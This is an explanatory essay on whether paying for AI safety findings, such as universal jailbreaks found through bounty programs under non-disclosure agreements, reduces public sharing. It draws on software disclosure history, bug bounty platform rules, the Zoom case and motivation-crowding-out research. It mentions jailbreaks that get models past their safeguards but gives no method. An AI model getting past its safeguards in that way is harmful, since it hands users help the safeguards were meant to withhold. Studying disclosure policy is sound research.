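# Does paying for AI safety findings reduce open sharing of them?

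## What counts as paying, sharing and crowding out

Companies that develop AI models pay outsiders to find ways the models can fail, often on the condition that the finder keeps the result private. For example, a researcher might find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests its safeguards should block. If the model is one of OpenAI's and the requests concern dangerous biology, the researcher can apply to a private program that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and requires everyone accepted to sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The researcher could instead post the jailbreak on X the same day, but would not be paid for it.

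Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing non-profit FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that jailbreakers have two bad options. They can sign an agreement that can keep a finding secret indefinitely, or they can post the finding publicly, which reveals it to anyone who wants to misuse the model before the company has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to post on X.

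The open question is whether, over many such choices, the public ends up knowing less about the failures of AI models than it would have if nobody had offered money. Answering it requires fairly exact terms, because people in this field use "disclosure" for both a private email to a company and a fully detailed public post.

### Findings, and ways of paying for them

A safety finding is evidence that an AI model or its safeguards can fail in a harmful way. Examples include a jailbreak or a bad evaluation result, such as a test in which a model gives real help with a cyberattack. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the channels for reporting AI problems, uses a similar term, "flaw", for conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of some policy, written or implied, about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A finding is what somebody knows about a flaw in the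 system and can show, so a company can buy the finding or keep it secret by contract while the flaw remains unfixed.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet stated criteria. Participants who find nothing earn nothing, and Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) uses this to distinguish bounties from paid red-teaming, in which people attack a system to see whether its defenses hold. OpenAI, for instance, paid invited experts a salary to red-team GPT-4 before its release. In contract evaluation, an outside organization tests a model under an agreement with the developer, as FAR.AI does for several companies. When the model is still unreleased, the agreement controls access as well as publication, because nobody outside can test the model without the developer's permission.

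A vulnerability disclosure program lets people report flaws without a promise of payment. Anthropic runs one for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, and may publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic.

Payment and secrecy often go together, but a company can choose either one alone. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises software suppliers against blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also suggests that suppliers consider paying bounties, so the agencies evidently see no conflict between paying researchers and letting them share their findings.

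### From full disclosure to silence

The terms for publishing findings come from software security. Many of them go back to CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinated fixes among the affected companies.

In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, sometimes without warning the company. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, its defenders want users to see how bad a problem is and other researchers to be able to reproduce it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix (the embargo), and then publishes. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any such figure as a starting point for negotiation. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, waits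 90 days and adds 30 more if a patch exists but few users have installed it, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy from the disclosure project disclose.io.

An embargo is easy to confuse with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the sharing of specified information. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* sets them apart on several counts:

- An embargo is an informal agreement among peers. An NDA binds in law, and breaking it can bring penalties.
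- An embargo must have a definite end date, and the participants may not keep extending it so as to put off publication forever. An NDA need not end.
- Anyone can walk out of an embargo at any time, at some cost to their reputation. A signatory cannot walk out of a contract that way.

CERT/CC adds that many bug bounties are in effect non-disclosure agreements with a reward for compliance. A finder who publishes early loses the reward and, in some of these programs, also the company's promise not to pursue legal claims over the testing.

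Many bounties fall between coordinated disclosure and permanent silence. The finder reports to the company, which alone decides whether to make the finding public. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this discretionary disclosure and puts most bug bounty programs in that class.

Open sharing here means making a finding public, immediately or after a delay, in enough detail for others to learn from it. This includes full disclosure and coordinated disclosure, but not unannounced fixes or confidential reports to a government.

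Permission to publish does not count as sharing either, because nobody has to write up a finding when an embargo ends. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure, but they found little evidence that AI developers make the reports they receive public. A program's written rules limit how much people can share, but finding out how much they do share requires separate evidence.

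### Who learns of a finding

CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" For an AI safety finding, it helps to distinguish three groups of recipients. The first is the model's developer, who can fix the problem. The second is other developers, whose models may have the same flaw, and governments, which may have to respond to it. The third is the public, which includes customers, journalists and the researchers who would build on the result.

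Payment can increase what one group learns and reduce what another learns. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on problematic outputs of ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for its own services. When Rethink Priorities wrote about the contest the following year, OpenAI had not released the entries, so the public could see only what entrants had chosen to post themselves.

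Discussions that contrast "the company" with "the public" tend to leave out governments and other developers. Other developers matter because a universal jailbreak for one company's model may work on a rival's. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a finder who has signed a bounty's NDA may not clearly have the right to do that. In that case, a finding that was sold reaches fewer developers than one that was given away. Findings can also reach other developers without reaching the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets its member companies share such information among themselves without making it public.

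Attackers also read public posts, so whether a finding should be public is a separate question from whether payment makes it less likely to be published.

### How payment could reduce open sharing

Payment could do this through three channels, and they call for different remedies.

**Silence by contract** is the loss of sharing that occurs because the terms of payment forbid or delay publication, even though the finder may still want to publish. HackerOne, a large platform that hosts bounty programs, allows a mild form of this in its rulebook, *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A researcher may insist on coordinated disclosure even where a program restricts it, provided the researcher declares this at the start, but the program then no longer has to pay, so payment can in effect depend on staying quiet. A stricter contract removes this choice once the researcher signs. OpenAI's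 *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which set the terms for the predecessor of its current biology program, put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

A finding under an NDA is no loss to the public, though, if the hunter started looking only because of the prize, since the public wouldn't have heard about it without the prize either. In 2023, Rethink Priorities rightly limited the worry to hunters who would have been exploring the models anyway, saying private bounties would give them a reason not to publish.

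**Motivation crowding out** is a drop in people's own desire to do something, caused by paying them or others for it. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s. Here it would mean that someone who used to probe models out of curiosity or public spirit comes to see the work as a job, and stops when the fee seems too low. It could also affect unpaid volunteers who see strangers collecting $50,000 for the kind of work they give away. Neither effect requires a contract that forbids anything.

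**Diversion of effort** happens when researchers move time from unpaid, shared work to paid work without a change in motives. A researcher who has ten free hours a week and spends eight on a bounty has two left for the public write-up, even if they value the write-up as much as before.

Contract restrictions, diversion and crowding out look much alike from outside, because in each case a person who used to publish has stopped. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the person publish again. If a contract is the cause, changing its publication clause should be enough, even if the pay stays the same. If the person's time was diverted to a bounty, the old work should resume once the bounty closes. Crowding out is the worrying case, because the person may still have little wish to share after the payments end.

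### The test

Suppose that without payment people make n₀ findings in some period and publish a share p₀ of them. With payment they make n₁ findings and publish a share p₁. Public knowledge, counted in findings, falls when

n₁ × p₁ < n₀ × p₀.

For the public to gain, payment must increase the number of findings by a larger factor than it reduces the published share. If the published share drops to a third of what it was, the number of findings must more than triple. If p₁ is zero, the public can't gain, however many findings there are.

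Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers make 40 findings without payment and publish 60% of them, so the public learns of 24. With payment, they make 100 findings and publish 20%, so the public learns of 20. That is four fewer than before, although the developer now learns of all 100. If researchers still published only 20%, they would need to make 120 findings for the public to learn of 24 again.

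Splitting the same invented figures by source shows where the loss comes from.

| | Findings | Share public | Number public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment on offer | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Payment on offer: outside the paid program | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Payment on offer: inside the paid program | 70 | about 3% | 2 |
| Payment on offer: total | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Unpaid researchers still publish 60% of what they find, but they now find 30 things instead of 40, so the public gets six fewer findings from them. The paid program adds two public findings. The table cannot show what happened to the other ten findings. The researchers may have made the same discoveries and sold them under an NDA (silence by contract), spent the hours on another paid target (diversion), or lost interest (crowding out).

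The result can depend heavily on the program's terms. If the paid program allowed seven of its 70 findings to be made public instead of two, the public total would be 25, and the program would increase the number of public findings instead of reducing it.

These quantities are hard to measure. The comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had offered payment for the same models over the same months, which no one can observe. Before-and-after figures are a poor substitute because the models and the number of people testing them change at the same time. CERT/CC also notes that data on non-disclosure are scarce because undisclosed flaws are, by definition, hidden. Usually only the company knows how many findings it has bought, so outsiders can count the published findings but have to guess at the rest.

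Even a perfect count would treat all findings as equal, though their value varies widely. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the 1,500 entries in the ChatGPT contest had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, while a single universal jailbreak can matter a great deal. Severity may also affect which findings go unpublished. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it left jailbreaks out of scope and pointed researchers to its private campaigns for certain types of harm. If the worst findings bring both the largest rewards and the strictest contracts, a simple count understates what the public loses.

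It is unclear what counts as one finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Someone could fairly count these as hundreds of findings or as two weak sets of safeguards.

Published reports also vary in detail. On HackerOne, a company can release a full report, with the technical content and attachments, or a limited one with only a summary and a timeline. A summary may be enough for a customer deciding whether to rely on a product, but it is little help to a researcher trying to reproduce the result or check whether the fix works.

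Delayed publication also matters, and even the customary 90 days can be long in AI. The testing phase of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. If the program had allowed publication after 90 days, a jailbreak reported on the first day would have become public on July 27, just as GPT-5.5 went out of scope and left GPT-5.6 as the only model on which OpenAI would pay for findings. The jailbreak would still be useful to know about if GPT-5.6 had the same weakness, but otherwise it would be mostly of historical interest.

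## The view that payment buys silence

On one view, a company that pays bounties is mainly buying contractual silence about flaws that many finders would otherwise have reported and written up for free. Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from software security, where researchers have complained about bounty terms for years.

### How coordinated disclosure became the norm

In the 1990s, researchers and software companies disagreed about whether publishing flaws made anyone safer. Technology lawyer Kendra Albert recalls both positions in a conference talk, *Everything Old Is New Again* (2025). Supporters of full disclosure argued that companies would not fix their bugs until someone called them out publicly. Companies answered that publication let attackers exploit flaws before users had a patch, especially when the flaws were hard to fix.

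Some companies went to court. In 2005 the researcher Michael Lynn worried that Cisco, which makes network equipment, had patched a serious flaw without pressing customers to install the patch. He prepared a talk for the Black Hat hacker conference that would explain the basic idea but not how to exploit it. According to Bambauer and Day's *The Hacker's Aegis*, Cisco persuaded a federal judge to issue a restraining order against the presentation and made the organizers rip out his printed slides.

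The compromise was coordinated disclosure, which lets the finder publish when the embargo ends even if the company has done nothing. Otherwise a slow company would have little reason to hurry. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that companies had accepted the arrangement only because full disclosure was the norm, and that it would remain a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". He repeated the point in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), where he endorsed Albert's talk.

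### What the bounty platforms changed

A bounty platform runs programs for many companies. *Bounty Everything*, a study by Ellis and Stevens based on interviews with hackers, found that platforms now structure the vast majority of bounty work. Anyone who wants to earn bounties therefore usually has to deal with the platforms' rules on publication, which differ from coordinated disclosure in several ways.

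Many programs are private, meaning only invited researchers can take part. HackerOne's private programs are "subject to strict non-disclosure by default", and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* advise anyone who intends to publish not to join one. Bugcrowd, another large platform, forbids participants even to mention that a private program exists. In 2020, Bugcrowd told the security publication CSO that 90% of its programs were invitation-only. All programs on a third platform, Synack, were invitation-only at the time.

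In public programs, the finder usually needs the company's consent to publish. For new public programs, Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure, which its *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* defines as publication after the flaw is fixed and with the company's permission. The smaller platform Federacy gives almost the same definition in *What is a Disclosure Policy?*, but it also lets the finder publish 90 days after reporting, even if the company has neither fixed the flaw nor given permission. Bugcrowd sets no such deadline, so a company there can put off publication forever.

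Bugcrowd also applies its disclosure rules to reports that a company rejects. A company can decide that a report does not describe a real flaw, pay nothing for it and still refuse to let the researcher publish it, although secrecy has no clear purpose if the flaw isn't real.

HackerOne has been more open than most of its competitors, but it has narrowed the finder's rights. Under its 2019 *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, a finder could publish if 180 days had passed and the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline for disclosure. The July 2026 version allows this only if the company has left a formal request unanswered for 180 days, despite reminders at least every 30 days, so a company can now prevent publication by refusing the request. The old right was not absolute, because program policies could override the guidelines in 2019 too. HackerOne also removed its suggestion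 that people who want to publish report directly to the company, outside the private program.

In the table below, the rules for two European platforms, YesWeHack and Zerocopter, come from *The Disclosure Gap*, a 2026 comparison by an unnamed researcher who hunts bounties. The other rows come from the platforms' own pages, including Intigriti's *Public disclosure of submissions* and HackerOne's customer guide *Disclosure*.

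| Platform | Default rule | When the finder may publish without consent |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, public programs | A report on a fixed flaw becomes public within 30 days of a request if nobody objects | After 180 days without an answer, unless program policy forbids it |
| HackerOne, private programs | Non-disclosure | Never |
| Bugcrowd, public programs | Publication after a fix, with the company's permission | Never |
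| Bugcrowd, private programs | Non-disclosure | Never |
| Intigriti | Written approval from both Intigriti and the company | Never |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for requesting publication | Never |
| Zerocopter | Explicit permission | Five years after the agreement ends |
| Federacy | Coordinated disclosure | 90 days after the report |

Companies can often change these defaults. The software company GitLab, for example, pays bounties through HackerOne, and under its *HackerOne Process* reports may become public after 90 days.

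None of the platforms' policy pages gives the share of reports that become public. The nearest figure is Bugcrowd's 90%, but it is six years old and counts programs rather than reports. The share can't be inferred from a platform's rules, because companies might grant most disclosure requests under strict rules or object to most under lenient ones. *The Disclosure Gap* asks platforms to publish how many reports they suppress, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

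Some platforms also restrict the threat to publish, which Schneier thought the whole arrangement depended on. HackerOne tells researchers in its *Post submission guide* not to "make threats of disclosure", and Bugcrowd treats such a threat as an offense that can contribute to a ban. There are good reasons to stop people from extorting money with an unpublished flaw, but coordinated disclosure permits a researcher to say "I will publish in 90 days if you don't fix this".

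### The Zoom case

In early 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, found that any website could pull a Mac user into a Zoom video call with the camera on. He emailed Zoom the details on March 26 and said he would publish in 90 days. The next day he declined a bounty because the terms would have barred him from publishing even after a fix.

*Assessing a Zoom Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Houshmand, 2020), a text for computer science students, reproduces Leitschuh's timeline. Zoom took ten days to confirm the flaw and first met him to discuss its planned patch on day 77, when he quickly found ways around the patch. On day 90 he discovered that Zoom had applied only the "quick fix" he had suggested in his first email. That fix stopped working on day 103. Zoom repaired it the next day, July 8, but Leitschuh had already found a way around it, and he published his findings. He estimated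 that at least 4 million Mac users were at risk.

Richard Farley (2019), Zoom's deputy security chief, replied the same day in *Response to Video-On Concern*. He wrote that Leitschuh had asked about a bounty and that Zoom had invited him to its private program, where non-disclosure was "common industry practice". Zoom considered the problem low-risk and had decided not to change how the application worked, although it would start saving users' video preferences. A day later, after heavy criticism, Zoom released a patch that removed the local web server Leitschuh had objected to.

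The developer Matthew Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, wrote that if Leitschuh had signed, Zoom would have paid him a small amount for a flaw it considered minor, he could never have talked about it, and "we'd presumably never have heard about it". This is conjecture, but Farley's own account makes it a strong one. The case is also unusually clear because Leitschuh had made his finding before Zoom offered him money, so the offer could not have encouraged the discovery. Accepting it would have kept from the public a finding that he had already promised to publish.

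But the offer did not silence Leitschuh, and the public knows about the case because he refused it. The same is true of Kevin Finisterre, who turned down a $30,000 bounty when the drone maker DJI demanded an NDA. Researchers who accept such terms don't write blog posts about it, so these cases show that the contracts can keep findings private, but not how often they do.

Leitschuh did not object to being paid. He recommended that others report Zoom flaws through the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers, gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw, and lets the researchers publish.

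### The critics' case against the platforms

In April 2020, after the Zoom case, a CSO investigation found that PayPal sent everyone who wanted to report a flaw, paid or not, to a private program on HackerOne, where they had to agree not to publish without PayPal's written approval. Anyone who reported another way lost the safe harbor, PayPal's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Even inside the program, PayPal decided "in our sole discretion" whether a researcher qualified for that protection. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that no vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne forbade all disclosure. CSO answered that PayPal's program did so in practice.

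Katie Moussouris, one of CSO's main sources, wrote Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy, served as HackerOne's chief policy officer and co-wrote ISO 29147, the international standard on receiving reports of flaws and informing users about them. She told CSO that mandatory non-disclosure "fundamentally breaks the process" in that standard, which includes giving guidance to the people affected. A company could perhaps meet this requirement by issuing its own advisory while the finder stays silent, but then the public would get only the company's version.

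She made a broader complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2020, which her firm, Luta Security, published as *FTC’s Settlement with Zoom*. She wrote that platforms enforce non-disclosure even after a company has fixed the flaw, so customers cannot judge which products are safe. Once the flaw is fixed, users no longer need the secrecy, and it mainly protects the company's reputation. In TechTarget's *Hackers vs. lawyers* (2021), she also described companies inviting a researcher into a "private program" with no other members, just to get the researcher to sign an NDA.

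Moussouris has interests on both sides. She told CSO that she would profit from a successful HackerOne stock offering, which makes her criticism more credible. But she also runs a consultancy that advises companies on bounties, and Zoom had been a client. Her statement to the commission that all commercial platforms require NDAs was too broad, given HackerOne's default for public programs.

Albert's talk turns these complaints into a general argument, which has roughly four premises:

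1. Companies are more likely to fix flaws when they expect someone to publish them.
2. Coordinated disclosure depends on an exchange, in which the finder stays quiet for a limited time and the public then learns of the flaw.
3. Companies sometimes direct reports to a bounty platform and make confidentiality a condition of submitting them.
4. That confidentiality can last forever.

The company therefore gets the finder's silence without having to meet a deadline in return. Albert concludes that platforms and companies should ban agreements that require non-disclosure.

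The platforms' own rules support the fourth premise. PayPal is an example of the third, as was Zoom in 2019, when people who contacted its support team about a security problem were directed to its private bounty. But Zoom later began to accept emailed reports from people unwilling to use its HackerOne form, and Albert claims only that such funneling happens "sometimes". The first premise fits the Zoom case and the history, though a company that has paid for a report presumably also wants to use it. The conclusion that payment reduces public knowledge requires one more premise, that many of these finders would otherwise have published.

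### When a promise of silence binds

Albert also warns researchers that not every such restriction is legally enforceable. But the general rule favors the companies. The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham, quoted on the privacy blog PogoWasRight, notes that contract law has long let people promise confidentiality, subject to the usual rules on how contracts are formed, interpreted and performed.

A contract requires agreement, so a researcher who emails a company without accepting any terms, as Leitschuh did, has promised nothing. But under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher accepts the rules by registering a username, possibly long before finding anything. US law also generally requires each side to give something in return. A researcher who was paid nothing for a rejected report might argue that the company gave nothing, though the company could point to its permission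 to test and its promise not to sue.

The wording of the terms can also matter. Bugcrowd's terms make every submission the company's confidential information unless the program states otherwise, and they transfer the researcher's rights in the results to Bugcrowd. They also exempt information that the recipient developed independently, which could be read to cover a researcher's own discovery. A court would have to decide which terms prevail, but the exemption looks weaker.

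Courts can also refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair or contrary to public policy. In Tripwire's *Bug bounties true safe harbors*, the legal scholar Amit Elazari described bounty terms as "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts that companies and platforms write alone. That does not by itself void them, since most consumer contracts are written the same way. David Hoffman, a contract scholar whose work the podcast Taboo Trades discusses, co-wrote a paper arguing that non-disclosure clauses in employment contracts violate public policy. A researcher could make a similar argument about a flaw that endangers users, but a bounty hunter who has other ways to report has a weaker case than an employee.

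Platforms seldom need a court to enforce their disclosure rules. According to *The Disclosure Gap*, HackerOne gives a final warning for a first unauthorized disclosure and a permanent ban for a second. Bugcrowd can cancel a researcher's rewards, including those from later programs. A researcher who lives on bounties would probably obey a nondisclosure clause even if no court would enforce it.

### The warning about AI bounties

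In 2023, when AI companies had little experience with safety bounties, Rethink Priorities warned that private bounties could keep bounty hunters from publishing their findings. It listed this as one of the two most significant downsides of trying safety bounties then, along with the time they would take organizers.

The loss would be serious because Rethink Priorities expected much of the benefit to come from publicity. Vivid examples of models going wrong could help persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, but a company running a private bounty would keep those examples to itself. Rethink Priorities therefore advised organizers to announce a disclosure policy in advance. Its highest-ranked design had organizers publish every submission they judged safe to release. It accepted full non-disclosure only as an option for invited testers with special access.

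This was a forecast, and Rethink Priorities cited no case in which an AI bounty had silenced anyone. Some AI companies have since adopted the kind of terms it feared, including OpenAI in its biology bounties. Part of the software argument may not apply well to AI, though, because Rethink Priorities expected flaws in AI systems to be harder to fix quickly. A publication deadline might therefore put pressure on a company that has no fix to offer. Publication would still inform the public, but it might leave a working jailbreak in circulation for longer.

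### Replies

The simplest reply is that researchers don't have to join private programs. HackerOne tells those who want to publish to stay out of them, and Leitschuh had no trouble refusing. Garrett points out that this choice is easier for some researchers than for others. One might get a much better job by giving a conference talk about a flaw, while another needs the bounty. Companies may also ask researchers to sign before saying how much they will pay, which Garrett thinks is never reasonable. If Moussouris is right about programs with a single member, some researchers' consent also rests on deception.

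Researchers who refuse to sign an NDA can still publish, and companies still face the threat of full disclosure as long as enough of them do. An NDA binds only the person who signed it, so another researcher may find the same flaw and publish it. Refusing can be risky, however, because the safe harbor from legal action often covers only people in the program. Rice told CSO that HackerOne removes companies that take unreasonable action against finders, and it had just removed the voting company Voatz. That offers some reassurance, but a removed company can still sue.

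Platforms also argue that without private programs, some companies would accept no reports at all. Rice told CSO that a private bounty can help a company build relationships with a few researchers before it opens a channel to everyone. Bugcrowd says it tries to dissuade clients from requiring non-disclosure in public programs, but will accept it "to get the program rolling". The concern is real for AI. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no disclosure policy. But the concern is a poor defense of permanent secrecy. A company that needs a quiet start could agree to allow publication later, and Zoom promised a public reporting program only after Leitschuh had published.

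A more damaging reply is that private programs may mostly replace work that was already confidential. *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it* (2018) criticizes platforms for selling penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its systems, as bounties. A researcher who stumbles on a flaw is unlikely to know that a private program exists, so the program gives that person no reason to report it. But companies have always kept penetration tests confidential, and hired testers would mostly not have examined those systems for free. If most private bounties are really penetration tests, most of their hidden findings would never have become public anyway.

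Leitschuh's finding was different because he made it before Zoom sent him any invitation. To measure the loss, a platform would have to count the private reports from people who, like him, had found a flaw before they received an invitation.

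## The view that payment weakens the wish to share

A second view is that paying for findings could reduce open sharing even if a company dropped every NDA, because payment can weaken people's own wish to share, an effect called motivation crowding out. The evidence for this effect comes from blood donors, students and villagers, so the view depends heavily on how well that evidence applies to people who break AI models.

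### Blood, puzzles and nuclear waste

The social scientist Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared the United States, where donors could sell their blood, with Britain, where they gave it for free. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of later research, separates two claims in the book. Titmuss thought payment would attract poorer people who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, so blood quality would fall. He also thought payment would drive away people who gave out of altruism, and only this second claim concerns crowding out.

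A year later the psychologist Edward Deci published three experiments in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 students solved spatial puzzles over three sessions. During a break, the experimenter left the room and secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles instead of, say, reading a magazine. One group earned $1 for each puzzle solved in the second session. In the third, Deci told that group the money had run out. These students spent much less of the break on puzzles than they had in the first session. The drop was smaller among students who were never paid.

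Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, credit the experiments with opening a new field but concede that the first had too few participants by modern standards and only a marginally significant effect. The second was smaller still, with two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team barely improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. In the third experiment he used praise instead of money, and the praised students stayed interested in the puzzles.

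Deci's claim was about what people do after payment stops. He did not dispute that money gets them to work while it lasts. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee went further in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), where money backfired while it was still on offer. They interviewed people about having a nuclear waste site in their neighborhood and found that an offer of compensation made them less willing to accept it. However, these were answers to an interviewer, so people could say that money wouldn't sway them without having to give any up.

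### Small payments

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) measured what people did while the money was on offer. In one experiment, 160 Israeli students received a flat fee for taking a 50-question test. A quarter of them earned nothing more, and the rest earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In the other experiment, 90 pairs of teenagers collected money for charity door to door. Some pairs got no commission, some got 1% of what they collected and some got 10%.

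| | No payment | Small payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each) |
| Charity: average shekels per pair | 239 | 154 (1% commission) | 219 (10% commission) |

Raising the test payment to 3 shekels made no further difference. In both experiments, participants did worse with a small payment than with none. People remember this result, but the evidence for it is weaker (p-values of about 0.09 and 0.10) than the evidence that a larger payment works better than a small one (0.0004 and 0.05).

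Much of the drop came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students paid 0.1 shekel per correct answer got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who earned nothing extra. But the ten best pairs of charity collectors on a 1% commission also collected less than the ten best pairs without one, 316 shekels compared with 439.

Gneezy and Rustichini also asked other students to play the employer. Of 53 who would earn a shekel for each correct answer someone else gave, 46 chose to give that person 0.1 shekel of it as an incentive. Paying that little led to worse results than paying nothing, and a company that sets a token bounty might make the same mistake.

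### How money could have this effect

One explanation is that people reinterpret their own motives. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their motives from their behavior, much as an outside observer would. Someone who solves puzzles for nothing concludes that she likes puzzles. Once she earns a dollar for each, she concludes that she does it for the money, and she loses that reason when the pay stops. Deci's version puts more weight on control, the feeling that somebody else is now directing what you do. Either version would explain why motivation falls after the pay stops. Deci expected praise to be harmless because people would take it as encouragement. In the early experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini review, a reward did no harm if people learned of it only after finishing, since it can't have been their reason for starting.

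Gneezy and Rustichini prefer a different explanation, that payment changes which norms seem to apply. If nobody mentions money, people treat the test as a favor or a challenge and do their best, but if they are offered 0.1 shekel, they treat it as a badly paid job. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the payment rule as a signal from which participants infer what the experimenter thinks the activity is for. On this account, the harm comes from introducing a small payment where there was none, and a larger payment can undo it. The explanation doesn't require that anyone be watching or that the payments end.

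Payment could also spoil the signal that an act was generous. This explanation has the most developed theory behind it.

### When observers cannot tell generosity from greed

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person deciding how much of a good deed to do. With their symbols changed to make them easier to read, the person chooses an amount *a* to maximize

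(g + m × y) × a − C(a) + x × [α × E(g | a, y) − β × E(m | a, y)].

- *g* is how much the person values doing the deed for its own sake, and *m* is how much they value money. Only the person knows either.
- *y* is the payment per unit of the deed, and *C(a)* is what the deed costs in time and trouble.
- *E(g | a, y)* is observers' best guess at the person's generosity, given what they did and what it paid. *E(m | a, y)* is the same guess about greed.
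- *α* and *β* are how much the person cares about looking generous and about not looking greedy.
- *x* is how visible the deed is.

In this formula, payment makes the deed more rewarding through *m × y*, which is the usual economic effect, but it also changes what observers conclude. When *y* is zero, nobody does the deed for money, so it is good evidence of generosity. Payment weakens that evidence because people who like money start doing the deed too. In the simplest case, where *g* and *m* are independent and each follows a bell curve, the weight observers put on the deed as evidence of generosity is 1/(1 + y²θ²), where θ is how widely people differ in *m* compared with *g*. If θ is 1, the weight falls from 1 with no payment to a half at *y* = 1 and a fifth at *y* = 2.

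A version with a yes-or-no choice and invented numbers shows how this can lower participation. Suppose 100 researchers are each deciding whether to publish a finding, and publishing takes 7 points of effort. Twenty are generous and value publishing at 4 points. Ten are money-minded, and the other 70 value neither publishing nor money. All of them like to look generous. Their image gain from publishing is the average generosity of those who publish minus the average generosity of those who don't. Someone then offers a payment for publishing, and the payment is worth 9 points to the money-minded and nothing to anyone else.

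| | Each generous researcher (20) | Each money-minded researcher (10) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 + 4 − 7 = 1, publishes | 0 + 4 − 7 = −3, does not |
| Payment, while the generous still publish | 4 + 2.67 − 7 = −0.33, stops | 9 + 2.67 − 7 = 4.67, publishes |
| Payment, after the generous have stopped | 4 − 0.89 − 7 = −3.89, does not | 9 − 0.89 − 7 = 1.11, publishes |

Without payment, everyone who publishes is generous, so publishing earns the full 4 points of image. With payment, ten money-minded researchers join the 20 generous ones, and the average generosity of the group falls to 80/30, or 2.67. That is too little for the generous researchers, who stop publishing. Publishing then looks like a sign of greed, but the money-minded keep publishing because the payment more than makes up for the loss of image. The number of people who publish falls from 20 to ten. The other 70 researchers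 never publish, with or without payment.

The example assumes that generous people don't care about the money. If the payment were worth 4 points to them as well, they would publish regardless of what the others did, and the total would rise to 30. The example also assumes that people can see who publishes. If they couldn't, no one would publish for free, and payment would raise the number from zero to ten. Bénabou and Tirole likewise find that payment backfires only over a certain range and only if people care enough about their image.

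Bénabou and Tirole point to an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could pass the $7 on to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. Men's answers changed much less (28%, 37% and 33%). Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts the recovery among women, because giving the money away makes the act look generous again. To explain the difference between the sexes, though, they have to assume that women care more about seeming compassionate.

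The same equations also describe a person with no audience who later remembers what she did but not why, and judges her own character by it. This makes the signaling explanation hard to separate from self-perception. It also means that payment could crowd out even anonymous work, because someone can lose the private satisfaction of having done it for free.

### The evidence from blood donors to villagers

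Field evidence has largely contradicted Titmuss's prediction about blood donors. According to IZA World of Labor, trials in several countries found that T-shirts, gift cards and time off work all increased the supply of blood without attracting a larger share of ineligible donors. Donors gave no less after a reward ended than before it began.

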